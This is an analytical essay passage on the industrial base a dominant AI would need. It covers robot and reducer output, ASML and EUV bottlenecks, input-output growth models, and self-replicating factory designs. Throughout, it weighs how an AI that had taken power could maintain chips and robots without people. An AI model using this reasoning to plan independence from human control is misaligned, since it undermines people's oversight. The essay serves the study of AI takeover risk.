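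The cap can rise. Denain and Rivière think a large demand shock could plausibly increase output 10 to 30 times. They point out that reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for chipmakers, and don't need clean rooms. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they expect the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

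Timothy Lee guesses that a workforce of 100 million or more humanoids would take 10 to 20 years to build. At 5 to 10 million a year, 100 million would take that long if output stopped growing and no robots wore out. But output would probably keep growing, and Denain and Rivière leave out what would speed it up most, robots building robots. They also assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion. Their forecast therefore describes the early years of a build-up better than the later ones.

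The study makes an AI's needs look easier to meet than they are, for two reasons. First, the robot in its parts list is fairly cheap and its hands are not very dexterous. If the industry adopted hands like those on the current version of Tesla's Optimus, which have about 50 actuators each, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Warehouse work doesn't require such hands, but repairing a vacuum pump in a chip plant may. Second, the study counts last year's finished motors but not their inputs, so it would miss a shortage of the rare-earth magnets that servo motors commonly use. *The Silicon Leash* puts China's share of rare-earth processing at 85 to 90 per cent.

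### How slowly supply answers demand

Memory chips are in short supply in 2026 because well-funded AI data centres want more than manufacturers can make, and the manufacturers are now buying equipment to expand. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 per cent this year. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in October that leading chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028.

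Much of the delay comes from steps that must happen one after another. Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, reports that ASML's advanced machines take more than a year to arrive after a customer orders them. The customer must then install the machine and get it working, and the first wafers may spend up to six months in the plant. A memory maker that ordered an EUV machine in October 2026 would be unlikely to sell chips made with it before 2028.

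ASML itself can't expand much faster. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 of its standard EUV machines this year and planned to increase that by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that the company plans capacity for 110 in 2028 and is looking at perhaps a dozen more. Even so, Fouquet expects to fall short of demand in both years. The first phase of a new manufacturing site will not open until 2029.

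ASML has many irreplaceable suppliers, but Fouquet says that its supply chain, including Zeiss, is not what limits its output. *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, a September Reuters report by Sterling, cites JPMorgan analysts who came to the same view after meeting the company's finance chief. They attribute the limit to the speed at which ASML assembles the machines. This would help an AI running the chain, since it could work on one company's assembly halls before it had to worry about 900 suppliers. Nobody knows which supplier would become the next limit if ASML doubled its speed.

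### Whether general AI would speed this up

Some people who work in chipmaking doubt that a shortage of intelligence is holding the industry back. Their main example is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Nobody can simulate all these interactions, so engineers run real wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and run more. AI could study the failures much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. It would also have to wait for concrete, which takes weeks to harden, and for long test runs of new equipment, because some faults appear only with time.

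One estimate is that an AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 per cent a year to about 17 or 18 per cent over the next two or three years. Capable robots would add little, according to the same analysis, because advanced plants already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

ASML's plans are evidence against so low a figure. The company intends to raise its output of EUV machines by about 30 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028 to meet customer demand, without any general AI. That is growth in machines made per year, not in chip capacity, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But the plans suggest that the industry's usual growth rate reflects companies' caution about investing as well as physical limits. A singleton wouldn't have to worry about building plants just before a slump.

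The argument about waiting is stronger. If an AI had to learn chipmaking through ten rounds of trial and error, each taking a six-month production run, it would need five years even if it drew the right lesson every time. It could reduce the total by testing many settings at once and starting new wafers every day, as plants already do, but no amount of spending would shorten the first round.

This would limit how fast an AI could expand or build its own base, but slow growth does no harm to an AI that only wants to replace what breaks. The doubts about robots also have different implications for such an AI. Maintenance and repair may be a small part of a plant's costs, but they are the part that still requires people, so an AI without people would need robots to do that work.

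### The silicon leash

*The Silicon Leash* goes further and claims that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years. It gives three reasons. The machines and plants take years to build. The engineers' tacit knowledge isn't recorded in any database, and an AI that seized power by force would lose it. The economy that supports the chip industry may also collapse, because the many people AI put out of work could no longer buy things.

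The essay's third reason is close to the dependence argument. The author argues that a company that makes photoresist also sells to makers of cars and medical devices. If those customers disappear, it can't shrink to serve AI alone, so it closes the product line. Hundreds of other specialised suppliers do the same, leaving gaps in the chain that money can't quickly fill. Big technology companies couldn't prevent this by buying up the chain, because that would take longer than the crisis. The author proposes a bargain in which people let the AI run the economy and the AI keeps both sides supplied.

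The range of 10 to 20 years is a judgment, though the essay gives some of the delays behind it. A chip plant takes three to five years, approving a new chemical supplier two to three, and a rare-earth processing plant seven to ten. An AI with enough resources could start all of these at once, so the longest delay would set the pace. That gives about ten years, plus time to make everything work together. The essay also mentions that ASML took 17 years to develop EUV, but ASML spent much of that time finding out whether the machine was possible. Ten years is therefore easier to defend than twenty, at least for an AI that inherits the designs. An AI that lost the designs, or had to begin with too few robots, could take longer.

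The essay illustrates tacit knowledge by comparing TSMC with Samsung. Both companies use ASML's machines and spend heavily on research, but the essay puts 2025 yields on 3-nanometre chips at more than 90 per cent for TSMC and about 50 per cent for Samsung. These are outside estimates, since companies guard their yields, but a gap this large would be very hard to explain by equipment. The gap is good evidence that know-how matters and that rivals can't easily copy it.

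It is weaker evidence that an AI couldn't do without that know-how, because Samsung does make the chips. At 60 chips to a wafer, 90,000 good ones take about 1,670 wafers with a 90 per cent yield and 3,000 with a 50 per cent yield. Even if 95 per cent of the AI's chips failed, it would need 30,000 wafers a year, which one EUV machine could still handle in less than five months at 25 passes each. A singleton with no competitors could accept the wasted electricity and chemicals, as long as the chips that passed the tests kept working.

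There are also signs that people can pass the knowledge on within a few years. According to the essay, TSMC gives American engineers 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan for its Arizona plant. At ASML, 52 per cent of employees have worked there for less than five years, although the company warns that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that new ones are taking longer and longer to learn the job. Both examples involve people who are willing to teach, and the essay's case is strongest against an AI that no one is willing to teach.

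Order books in 2026 show no sign of the collapse in demand, and Jacob reports that some of ASML's customers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. But this boom can't refute the essay, which places its crisis in the early 2030s, after unemployment has passed 30 per cent. A stronger objection is that a singleton could pay the photoresist company to keep its line open. That would subsidize one product line without requiring the AI to decide how many cars or medical devices anyone made. Such support would start to look like detailed management only if thousands of suppliers needed rescuing at once, each with failing suppliers of its own, because the AI would then have to find out who they were and what each needed.

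### What a count of suppliers leaves out

That map doesn't exist, which is the main weakness of supply-chain studies as evidence for either side. They describe the chain that companies built while trying to keep costs down. According to Silicon Canals, the young ASML relied on outside companies because it could not afford to make every part itself. ASML now says it has so few alternative suppliers because the parts of an EUV machine are so specialised that paying for a second source often makes no economic sense. Cost therefore explains both why the chain has so many companies and why so many of them have no competitors. An AI that cared less about cost could merge some steps, drop others or accept older chips, so the breadth of today's chain is an upper bound on what it would need.

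Counting parts also exaggerates the difficulty because it counts identical parts separately. TRUMPF's laser may have 450,000 parts, but a laser that size contains many identical screws, which one machine can make. The number of different kinds of part would be more useful, but companies seldom publish it.

Counting firms makes the chain look simpler than it is, because the count leaves out what workers know. Zeiss is one entry on ASML's supplier list, whether its mirrors depend on the skill of ten people or a thousand. Miller says that Taiwan's advantage includes the technicians who repair the tools, and that this expertise has built up in and around the island over many years. An AI could take over every company on a supplier list and still have a plant stop because it had lost a retired contractor who came in twice a year.

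Often the only way to learn whether a supplier is necessary is to see what happens without it. *The Silicon Leash* puts Ukraine's share of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that many lithography lasers use, at about half before 2022. That share made Ukraine look indispensable, but when the Russian invasion cut off much of the supply, chip plants kept running on stocks, recycled gas and neon from other countries. A singleton could run the same test deliberately by cutting off one supplier at a time while it still had stocks and could restore the supply.

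## Input-output models of an economy that reproduces itself

Nobody has a list of every supplier, but governments compile something coarser, called an input-output table, by asking businesses what they buy and from which industries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes the American table in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do. The Census Bureau runs the survey every five years, and the latest table, for 2017, covers 402 industries and gives each purchase in dollars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise.

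Such a table covers industries rather than individual companies such as Zeiss. One can use it to calculate the upstream inputs that an order for chips requires from every industry, and to determine whether a group of industries could keep going without buying anything from outside the group.

### Leontief's equation

The equation is x = Ax + d, where x lists the total output of each good and d is final demand, the part of that output that reaches final users. Each column of the matrix A gives the amount of every good that goes into one unit of one product, so Ax is the output that industries use up in supplying one another.

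Suppose an economy makes only chips, power and machinery, with these invented recipes:

| Input | For one unit of chips | For one unit of power | For one unit of machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Power | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Machinery | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

To make 100 chips a year, an AI needs 10 units of power and 30 of machinery. Making that power and machinery takes another 1.7 chips, 3.5 units of power and 7 of machinery, which need inputs of their own. Each round of inputs is smaller than the last, and the totals settle at 102.3 chips, 15.0 units of power and 40.2 of machinery. The formula x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, gives the same totals directly.

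This economy makes no consumer goods because it has no people. A second version adds workers, who need food, clothes and houses. Making each unit of chips, power or machinery then also takes 0.3 units of consumer goods, and making each unit of consumer goods takes 0.4 units of consumer goods, 0.1 of power and 0.2 of machinery. A third version replaces the workers with robots, which adds 0.05 units of machinery to the inputs for each unit of chips, power or machinery.

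| Output needed to deliver 100 chips | No workers or robots | Workers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 102.3 | 104.0 | 102.9 |
| Power | 15.0 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
| Machinery | 40.2 | 67.6 | 51.3 |
| Consumer goods | 0 | 100.1 | 0 |

Removing the workers eliminates the consumer industry, which was nearly as large as the chip industry. It also cuts power by almost half and machinery by 40 per cent, because much of both went into feeding and housing people. An AI that dismissed every worker in this economy would have fewer industries to run, but it would still have to run all the heavy industries, which are the hard ones.

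### Binder's growing economy

Binder applies the method to a fully automated United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He wants to know how fast such an economy could grow, so he needs to count its capital, the plants and machines that last for years, as well as what it uses up. Let B be the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and D the capital goods it must replace each year because they wore out. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

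x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g and the proportions between industries that allow it. In an invented economy with a single good, plants worth 100 units make 120 units a year. Production uses up 60 of those and repairs take 10, leaving 50 to build new plants, so the economy grows by half in a year. With many goods, the surplus also has to come in the right proportions, because spare copper can't make up for missing steel.

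Binder takes recipes for 398 sectors from the 2017 table and combines them with official figures on each industry's capital and how fast it wears out. He adds a sector that makes robots and another that runs data centres. He assumes that machines do all the work, that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017, and that the economy doesn't trade. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, replaces about four full-time employees. A server with eight GPUs replaces about 130. The server figure relies on a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could plausibly match a human brain. The plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

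The table below gives the growth rates for two ways of running the plants. Under emergency operation, they run day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Non-stop operation is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

| What the calculation includes | Growth per year, emergency operation | Growth per year, non-stop operation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
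| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. The rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. If the economy reinvests everything, it doubles in about 14 months at a rate of 0.59 and about 9 months at 0.95. If some output goes to consumption, it doubles in roughly 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

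Labour costs matter little. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half. Delays can matter more. In the table, materials are assumed to wait an average of six months before a new building comes into use, and one month before new equipment does. If the wait for buildings were two years, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 even with no wait for equipment.

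These results show what follows from full automation but don't establish whether it will happen. Vasco Grilo, reposting an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This limitation matters less here than it would in a forecast, because the question is what a dominant AI could do if it had the robots.

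The fastest-growing economy looks very different from the present one:

| Sector | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

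Six existing sectors rise from about 10 per cent of output to 62 per cent. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change a great deal, but the direction is clear enough. An AI that wanted to grow as fast as possible would devote most of the economy to making machines, metal and buildings.

### Getting there from today's economy

In the second part of the series, Binder models the change from one set of proportions to the other, using a simpler table of 71 sectors and holding people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy now makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Power, the slowest of the important sectors, takes 2.4 years to double with plants running day and night, or about four years with realistic construction delays. Binder says it would double again in about two more years.

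The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is ambitious but not absurd. Denain and Rivière found that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but the base was so small that they hesitate to call it a trend. If production kept that pace from the 16,000 made in 2025, the total would pass 20 million in a little over five years. Binder's robots also needn't be humanoids, and many would be cranes, excavators and arms bolted to a factory floor.

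Binder finds the fastest path by imagining a planner who decides how much every sector invests, but only as a device for solving the equations. In his account of how the change would actually happen, investors rush in and bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. The mathematics is consistent with either a planner or a market. The solution for the fastest-growing economy includes shadow prices, the values a planner would put on one more unit of each scarce good, and at those prices every sector earns the same rate of profit. Firms that faced those prices and sought profit could, in principle, keep to the same path. Input-output models therefore can't establish whether a singleton would have to make the decisions itself.

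An early stage of the build-up may not need robots. *The industrial explosion*, another essay on automated growth, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Binder also gives a simpler calculation that bears more directly on a singleton. Imagine an autonomous sector, staffed by machines, that reinvests everything it makes. Each year the rest of the economy, which produces Y, hands over a fraction f of its output. The sector's capital after t years is then

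K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

About 13 per cent of American GDP now goes into structures, equipment and housing. If the autonomous sector received all of that, total output would double in about five years. If it received 0.1 per cent of GDP, doubling would take about twelve years. A contribution less than a hundredth as large adds only seven years because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output.

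A singleton might therefore be able to use a light tax to build its own industrial base, leave everyone else's production alone, and stop collecting the tax once the base could replace its own machines. The plan is weakest at the start. The formula lets the autonomous sector begin at any size, but 0.1 per cent of American GDP is around $30 billion a year, about the price of one advanced chip plant, so in its first years the sector would have to buy most kinds of machine from outside.

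### How broad the solution is

Binder's first calculation already leaves out goods that only households buy. In the third part of the series, he also removes what industry buys for its workers. Offices are the largest saving. He also removes personnel departments and the lunches a mining company buys for its miners, and takes 10 per cent off the cost of factory buildings and vehicles to account for locker rooms and drivers' cabs. With construction delays as short as he thinks machines could make them, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. As in the invented economy, taking people out of a national economy saves a lot of material but does not remove any mine, steelworks or chip plant.

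In Binder's solution, every sector that sells to other producers, directly or through a chain of buyers, keeps some output, and only the proportions change. This may suggest that an AI's industrial base must be almost as broad as the economy.

But this breadth comes from the recipes he starts with. If steelmakers bought something in 2017, the automated steelworks in his model buys it too, and one small purchase is enough to keep a whole sector in the solution. His data centres, for example, are assigned the spending pattern of American data-processing firms, which includes advertising. A singleton has no use for advertising. It could drop that purchase at once, and might redesign its machines to avoid others that look more essential. The method doesn't separate necessary purchases from unnecessary ones, so its solution, like a list of today's suppliers, gives an upper limit on the breadth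 an AI would need.

Binder allows 97 goods that have changed little to be made by the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. In the model, much of heavy industry goes back to the oldest methods, which used more labour and less machinery and so suit an economy where labour is cheap. An AI could apparently run on a simpler metal industry than the present one. But it would still need the 2017 methods for robots and computing, because the earlier years had none that would work.

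In other respects the tables make industry look easier to run than it is. They treat everything in a sector as one product. "Machinery" includes farm equipment and pumps as well as machine tools, and in the transition model any of that capacity can make whatever machine the economy needs next. A 71-sector table can't show the limit that precision reducers put on humanoid robot production, because reducers have no row of their own.

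Using a more detailed table can raise the calculated growth rate as well as lower it. With free labour, Binder's 45-sector calculation for the United States gives 0.54 a year, while the 398-sector table gives 0.61. But even 398 sectors are far too coarse for the problem that matters most here. The table could contain an accurate average for all the machines in a chip plant without showing that one of them has only one maker.

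Leaving out trade makes this worse, because a closed American economy has to make everything at home, including things no American company makes. Binder in effect assumes that the American machinery industry can build EUV lithography machines at ordinary cost with ordinary skill. He ran a similar calculation for 18 rich countries and got broadly similar growth rates. That is reassuring about steel and concrete, but not about EUV machines, which only one company in one of those countries can assemble.

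The equations also set no minimum size for an industry. If the AI in the invented economy wanted one chip instead of 100, every output would fall to a hundredth of its previous level, and the machinery industry would make 0.4 of a unit. A small industrial base looks as practical as a large one only because the model assumes that factories can be scaled down to any size.

### Leading-edge chips

A reader of the series objected that production of the most advanced chips could limit growth in the rest of the economy. The reader thought that doubling this production every year would be hard with current technology, and that the difficulty might stop the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder, replying as djbinder, distinguished between how fast the economy could grow starting from today's plants and how fast it could grow with today's technology but plants chosen for growth. He saw no chip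 bottleneck in the second case, because semiconductors make up a small part of the capital even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and a sector with long lead times can compensate by being larger. He also doubted that chips would delay the transition from the first case to the second, but he hadn't investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

The sector's small share is a weaker reply than it looks. The reader doubted whether money could expand the sector, and a small share means only that expansion would be affordable if it could. In the invented economy, a unit of power needs only 0.02 chips, but no power can be produced without them.

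People in the industry doubt it too, at least for the next few years. Power is the slow sector in Binder's transition, but TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says the bottleneck is his company's supply of wafers, "not the power consumption" (quoted in a Center for a New American Security report on chip shortages, CNAS 2026). *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that general AI would speed up the growth of advanced chip capacity only slightly. For chips of all kinds, its author expects growth to rise from 7 per cent a year to at most 9.1 per cent, a rate at which production takes eight years to double. The author has spent more than three years putting AI into chip plants, but says the estimate is ultimately a guess.

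That guess covers the next two or three years, whereas Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that has already rebuilt itself around growth, so both could be right. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by about 30 per cent a year, which would double output every two years and eight months. That is much faster than the pessimist expects, but less than half as fast as Binder's economy would need if chip production had to keep up with everything else.

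The chip industry might not have to keep up. Nvidia shipped about 3 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, enough to fill 375,000 servers. At 130 workers per server, one year's chips could do the work of some 49 million people. If Binder is right about computing, the chip industry could grow slowly for years and still supply all the machine labour used early in an industrial explosion. If each worker's job takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips replace fewer than 500,000 people, and the reader's objection is probably correct. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he doesn't expect this to last. The disagreement therefore depends more on how much computing it takes to do a person's job than on chip plants, and that amount can't be worked out from an input-output table.

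Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find a different limit, a shortage of skilled people. They think it unlikely that chip manufacturing could support more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That is enough to run one brain's worth of computing, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, for over 30 trillion years. Their reason is more interesting than their number, because Binder's model has no such shortage. He assumes that machines already do every job in the chip plant, including those that take engineers years to learn.

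Another reader suggested a partial solution. EUV lithography may be hard to expand quickly, but production of chips with larger circuits, which don't require it, should be much easier to expand. An AI could use those chips for robots and factory controls and keep the most advanced ones for its own thinking.

### Upkeep

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow. An AI that only wants to last needs only zero growth, which is far easier to achieve. In the one-good economy, plants worth 100 made 120 units a year, used up 60 and spent 10 on repairs. If output fell to 20 and inputs to 10, the remaining 10 units would still cover the repairs, so an economy one-sixth as productive could survive indefinitely. The AI would need slightly more than that, since it also has to take chips out of the economy to run on.

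Most of the constraints that slow growth in Binder's model hardly affect an economy that only maintains itself. A two-year wait for a building greatly slows an economy that doubles every year, but an AI with a stable industrial base can start the replacement two years early. Growth needs ever more ore, but upkeep can reuse old metal, and nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Running everything on solar panels and four-hour batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, which is still far above zero. Binder adds that much of the wear in official statistics is really obsolescence, which a singleton could ignore.

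The existing economy passes this test with people doing the work. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. A singleton that left this arrangement in place would inherit an industrial base that already maintains itself. If it wanted faster growth, it would have to shift a large part of output from consumption to investment. That would change one ratio, which governments influence through taxes, and wouldn't by itself require the AI to choose how many pumps to make.

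Input-output accounting also gives an upper limit on how large the upstream industries have to be. In a closed economy, such as the world as a whole, the value that all industries add to a product, from the mine onwards, sums to its price. A product that draws on 400 industries therefore accounts for no more of the economy's total value added than an equally priced product that draws on ten.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts the full cost of an eight-GPU server at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. A million chips would need 125,000 of these servers, costing $53 billion in total. Replacing all of this every six years would cost about $9 billion a year, and electricity would add perhaps another $1 billion. The American economy produces around $30 trillion a year, so the AI's upkeep would take about 0.03 per cent of its output, spread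 over hundreds of industries.

The AI gets that price only because other customers pay for most of the chip plant and the wafer maker, and nearly all of the copper mine. It would lose that price if it built the same supply chain for itself.

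## Engineering designs for industry that builds its own parts

An AI that built its own supply chain would want the smallest one that worked. Engineers who plan industry in space have studied this problem since the late 1970s, because launching anything to the Moon is very expensive and a factory that made its own parts would need fewer deliveries. Their designs are the nearest thing to a blueprint for an AI's own base, although almost none have been built.

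### Three measures of closure

Engineers usually measure closure by mass. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) lists the first machines for a lunar industry, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and robots. Together they weigh about 7.7 tonnes, of which electronics make up 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent. A factory that made everything except the electronics would have 95 per cent closure by mass but couldn't build a working robot on its own.

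Another way to measure closure is to count kinds of part. If a plant uses 2,000 kinds of part and can make all of them except one type of bearing, it has 99.95 per cent closure by this count, but its machines will still stop when those bearings wear out.

The machines that make chips are far heavier than the chips themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) puts the ratio at about 35,000 to one, for a machine of several tonnes that itself contains a few ounces of chips. Bringing in the chips is much easier than bringing in the machine, so designers almost always put microelectronics at the top of their list of outside parts.

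Closure by information is the share of its own control that a system can supply. A lunar factory that people steer from Earth lacks it, however many parts it makes. A capable AI could steer the factory instead, but if the chips it runs on come from outside, its control of the factory depends on chip deliveries.

As Szabo warned, a machine added to make a missing part needs parts of its own. A 1980 NASA summer study, published in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), gives a condition for the list of parts to stop growing. If making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, the list grows forever. If it requires half a new part, a plant with 1,000 parts needs another 500, then 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. At 0.9 new parts, the total is 10,000. The NASA team pointed out that the world's factories already make all their own machines, so some finite list must work. A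 short list might not, and neither the team nor Szabo had a figure for the minimum.

### Running down a store of parts

Suppose an AI has a 100-tonne plant that makes 95 per cent of its own mass, and 500 tonnes of outside parts in store. Each new tonne of plant uses 50 kilograms of those parts, so the AI can add 10,000 tonnes before the store is empty. If the plant doubles in mass every year, the store runs out after log₂(10,100/100), or about 6.7, years. Growth then stops unless the plant makes a larger share of its own mass or outside supply resumes.

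| Closure by mass | Plant that 500 tonnes of parts can add | Time until the store is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 tonnes | 5.7 years |
| 95% | 10,000 tonnes | 6.7 years |
| 99% | 50,000 tonnes | 9.0 years |
| 99.9% | 500,000 tonnes | 12.3 years |

Stockpiling does little for a plant that grows this fast. Doubling the stockpile to 1,000 tonnes gives the AI one more year, and so does halving the share of parts it can't make.

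An AI that stopped expanding its plant early would do far better. If it stopped at 1,000 tonnes, it would have used 45 tonnes of outside parts and have 455 left. If a tenth of the plant wore out each year, repairs would take five tonnes of outside parts a year, so the store would last about 90 years. An AI that expanded its plant until the store was empty would have a plant ten times as large, which would need about 50 tonnes of outside parts a year, with none left to supply them.

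This calculation treats all outside parts as interchangeable, but a real stockpile can run out of one part while others remain. An AI with 400 tonnes of bearings and no memory chips could not replace the chips that fail. Parts also deteriorate in storage, and chips may fail more often than steel frames.

### Designs for the Moon

The NASA team's factory starts as a 100-tonne seed. Robots land with it, pave a platform 120 metres across, put up a solar canopy and install equipment to extract materials from lunar soil, make parts and assemble them. Setting up takes a year. After that, the seed makes 100 tonnes a year of the materials and machines it is made of, which is enough to copy itself. After ten working years, there would be 512 factories. Growth is faster if finished factories help build the next one, since two can build a third in half a year and three can build a fourth in a third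 of a year. At that pace, there would be more than 12,000 after ten years.

These figures assume full closure. The team considered this possible in principle but thought partial closure might be more practical in the near term. Earlier studies had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable for particular products made in space. The remainder might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The seed's mass budget allows three tonnes for electronics in its parts-making section, while a single modern EUV lithography machine weighs more than the entire seed. The team described its numbers as crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle.

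Metzger and colleagues start with a less capable plant and improve it over six generations. The first machines build cruder successors from poor alloys, and later generations gradually return to modern technology. Earth first sends complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. The lunar factories make 90 per cent of their electronics in the third generation, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and 100 in the sixth. Chipmaking requires the third generation to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that the fourth can put up dust-free laboratories for the lithography machines.

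The slow version of this plan launches a total of 12 tonnes from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. The fast version launches 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Both versions depend on the industry making a growing share of its own parts on schedule. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with it.

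The fast version also assumes that each 3D printer produces half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote, and at that rate a generation could take up to ten years instead of two. They expect that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, where they are hard to build.

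Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, aims for full closure from the start. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he writes that a factory must then make every one of its parts and every tool needed to make them. Each unique part lengthens that list, so he considers standard parts essential. In *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (2021), he proposes a 10-tonne seed that costs $7.5 billion to launch. He gives a total of more than 1.5 million factories within 13 generations, which implies that each makes about two copies per generation.

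At that launch price, even small imports would be too expensive for Ellery's plan. Sending 1 per cent of the mass of 1.5 million factories from Earth would cost more than $100 trillion. An AI on Earth would pay ordinary freight rates, so it could keep importing as long as its suppliers were willing or under its control.

Some recent designers have given up on full closure for now. The spacecraft in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) would copy only part of itself and carry other components, such as laser optics, from Earth. A machine that could print solar arrays and optics would be too large and complex for the probe to copy easily.

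Nobody has built any of these factories, though engineers have built some of the pieces. NASA and its partners have field-tested lunar excavators and plants that extract oxygen from soil, the latter on a Hawaiian volcano in 2008 and 2010. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, another paper from Carleton, describes work on 3D-printing electric motors and, to a lesser extent, electronics. Printed motors would help a plant that builds robots, but accelerators would be much harder to print.

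Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends designing future technology on paper. One of its examples is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch AI admits it picked successes, and says such work is better at showing that a path to a technology exists than at predicting when the technology will arrive. The lunar designs fit that description. The NASA team thought in 1980 that work on a simple laboratory replicator could begin immediately, but 46 years later there is still no factory that copies itself from raw materials.

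### Shortening the list of inputs

A designer can make closure easier by using fewer materials. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of itself. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions American industry does would need 2,984 kilograms, while one restricted to 18 elements would need 45. In both cases the first 90 per cent of closure takes no more than 14 kilograms, so most of the digging is for small amounts of scarce elements. An AI on Earth could mine concentrated ores and would dig much less, but using fewer elements would still spare it from building whole mines and refineries.

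Machines made from crude lunar alloys are worse than the originals. Metzger and colleagues assume they weigh 2.5 times as much, because parts made of weak metal have to be thicker. Heavier machines also take longer to make.

Mechanical controls can replace some electronics. The machines in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) are mechanical automata, made on site with 18th- and 19th-century methods. The design is credited with 100 per cent closure "until the 'vitamins' are exhausted", so it still depends on a store of outside parts. Mechanical controls might work for a machine that repeats one task, but they can't run an AI.

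Older chips are a more realistic option for the AI itself, but they use more electricity. Cao and colleagues found that V100s, which TSMC made without EUV machines, use forty times as much power as modern accelerators for the same work. At that ratio, work that takes 1.5 gigawatts on a million modern accelerators would take 60 gigawatts on V100s. That would require about 300 gigawatts of solar panels, half of what the world installed in 2024. A singleton might accept that to avoid depending on EUV, but it would still need a modern chip plant with older lithography machines, photoresist and very pure silicon.

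People have made working chips with much simpler equipment. Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 100 transistors in a garage in 2021, using second-hand equipment. In Japan, the Minimal Fab project has developed chipmaking machines about 30 centimetres wide that process half-inch wafers without a clean room. Small plants like these might eventually supply an AI with simple chips for motors and sensors, but they are no substitute for TSMC. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, and neither of its two processor chips would fit on a half-inch wafer. Small plants also buy their wafers and chemicals from the existing industry, so they shrink only the last steps of the supply chain.

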